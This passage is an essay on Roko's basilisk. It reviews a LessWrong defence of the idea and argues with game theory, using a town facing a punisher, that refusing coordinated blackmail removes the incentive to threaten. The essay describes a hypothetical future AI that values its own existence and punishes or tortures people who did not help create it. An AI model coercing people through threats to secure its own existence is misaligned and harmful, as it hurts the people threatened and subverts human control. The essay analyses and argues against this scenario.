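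Roko's basilisk resembles Pascal's mugging because the threatened harm can be as large as anyone imagines, and the only evidence for it is an argument. But the AI, unlike the mugger, would not need magical powers, so the resemblance alone is not enough to dismiss the threat.

### A recent defence of the basilisk

The LessWrong post that replaced Roko's original AI with one that cares about its own existence reviews the usual reasons for dismissing the basilisk and finds none of them conclusive. It argues that Pascal's god could be anything, while the basilisk would come from this planet, perhaps within a few decades, and people alive now might affect whether it exists. The post therefore concludes that the opposite possibilities need not cancel out.

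That is a fair criticism of the claim that they cancel exactly, but it does not show which of them is more likely. Rowan's avengers would also come from this planet, and so would an AI that did not care who had helped it.

The author makes a similar argument about rival AIs. If logical decision theories are as good at producing cooperation as their supporters say, future AIs should be able to coordinate their threats instead of undermining each other. The author also considers at length whether they could equally agree not to torture anyone, since many kinds of minds could benefit from a general rule against harming each other. But very intelligent AIs might leave humans out of the agreement, much as humans exclude animals from theirs even though they would object to being treated that way themselves. The author concludes that nobody knows which rule the AIs would adopt.

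One objection is that people cannot predict a superintelligent AI. The author replies that people need to understand only the part of its reasoning that decides whether to punish, and that the argument for the basilisk already contains this part. But a person who finds that argument convincing would find it just as convincing if the AI were going to reject it.

The author recommends that someone already caught up in these thoughts should help to speed up AI, even if they put the chance that the basilisk is real at only 0.1 percent, because sufficiently terrible torture would matter more to them than anything else. One reader replied that the author had considered only how bad the torture would be, and not whether it was likely enough. The reader thought that a hostile AI was more likely to kill people than torture them, and that worrying about the basilisk was a bad use of time for anyone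 but a specialist in decision theory. To study the question, the reader proposed sketching a program that concludes, step by step, that somebody can blackmail it acausally, and then checking whether each step is valid. The author answered that a very strong counterargument would be enough, even without a proof, but that nobody had offered one.

A threat that depends on many conditions can be very unlikely even if nobody can rule out any of them, though several inconclusive objections do not amount to a proof. If the basilisk requires five conditions, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five hold is one in 100,000. These numbers are only illustrative, as is the author's figure of 0.1 percent.

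More importantly, nobody can prove that helping is safe either. If a harm is so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else, the same is true of a tiny chance that helping causes it. The person still has to compare p₁ with p₂, and can't tell which is larger from the lack of a proof against the basilisk. Speeding up AI could also increase the risk from every other dangerous AI, including those that would kill people without threatening anyone.

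Some readers fear that they have already thought about the basilisk too much and that it is too late to commit to refusing. But according to Yudkowsky and Soares, followers of functional decision theory do not need to commit in advance, because they can adopt the best policy when the need arises. Roko's argument relies on such theories to explain why the AI would punish anyone. A person who accepts one can also use it to decide how to respond, and in the blackmail cases above, the best policy under that theory is to refuse unless the blackmailer makes too many mistakes.

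### When one refuser is not enough

Refusing protects a target from blackmail when the blackmailer can predict what that particular person will do. A punisher who knows only how people in general behave will not spare one person for refusing, so targets face a coordination problem in which refusing protects them only if enough others refuse too.

Suppose a punisher can threaten a whole town of 100 people but cannot tell who will pay. He gains 3 from each person who pays and spends 1 to punish each person who refuses. If a share w of the town refuses, he gains an average of 3(1 − w) − w = 3 − 4w per person. He will therefore threaten the town as long as fewer than 75 percent would refuse.

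If 70 of the town's 100 people would refuse, the punisher gains 30 × 3 − 70, or 20, by threatening everyone. The refusers lose 10 each, while the 30 who pay lose only 3. A payer who switches to refusing alone loses 10 instead of 3 and doesn't stop the threats. But if six payers switch together, 76 people refuse, and the punisher leaves the town alone because he expects to lose 4. The six then save 3 each, and the original refusers save 10 each.

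A ban on paying could help the town. The penalty for paying would have to exceed 7 to make refusal better for someone who has already received a threat. But the authorities would have to find out who had paid, and punish people who were already victims.

The protection could also weaken without anyone noticing, as a group where nobody offends can run short of willing punishers. Once the threats stop, people who would secretly give in do as well as the refusers, so the number of real refusers could fall below 75.

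Logical decision theories might help if many people reason in the same way. Suppose 60 people in the town already refuse and another 20 reason so similarly that they will all decide the same way. If each of the 20 treats the decision as one for all of them, they will refuse, bring the total to 80 and end the threats. But people can seldom be sure that enough others think as they do. Someone who refuses because they expect the other 19 to refuse too could be the only one of the 20 who does, and lose 10.

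A future AI might similarly judge from historical records how people in general had responded to the idea of punishment. Even if people could somehow foresee its policy, it would have reason to threaten them only if enough of them gave in. Each person who gave in would give it slightly more reason to threaten everyone else too. If most people ignored the argument, as Roko's first readers mostly did, the AI would gain little from a policy of punishing them.
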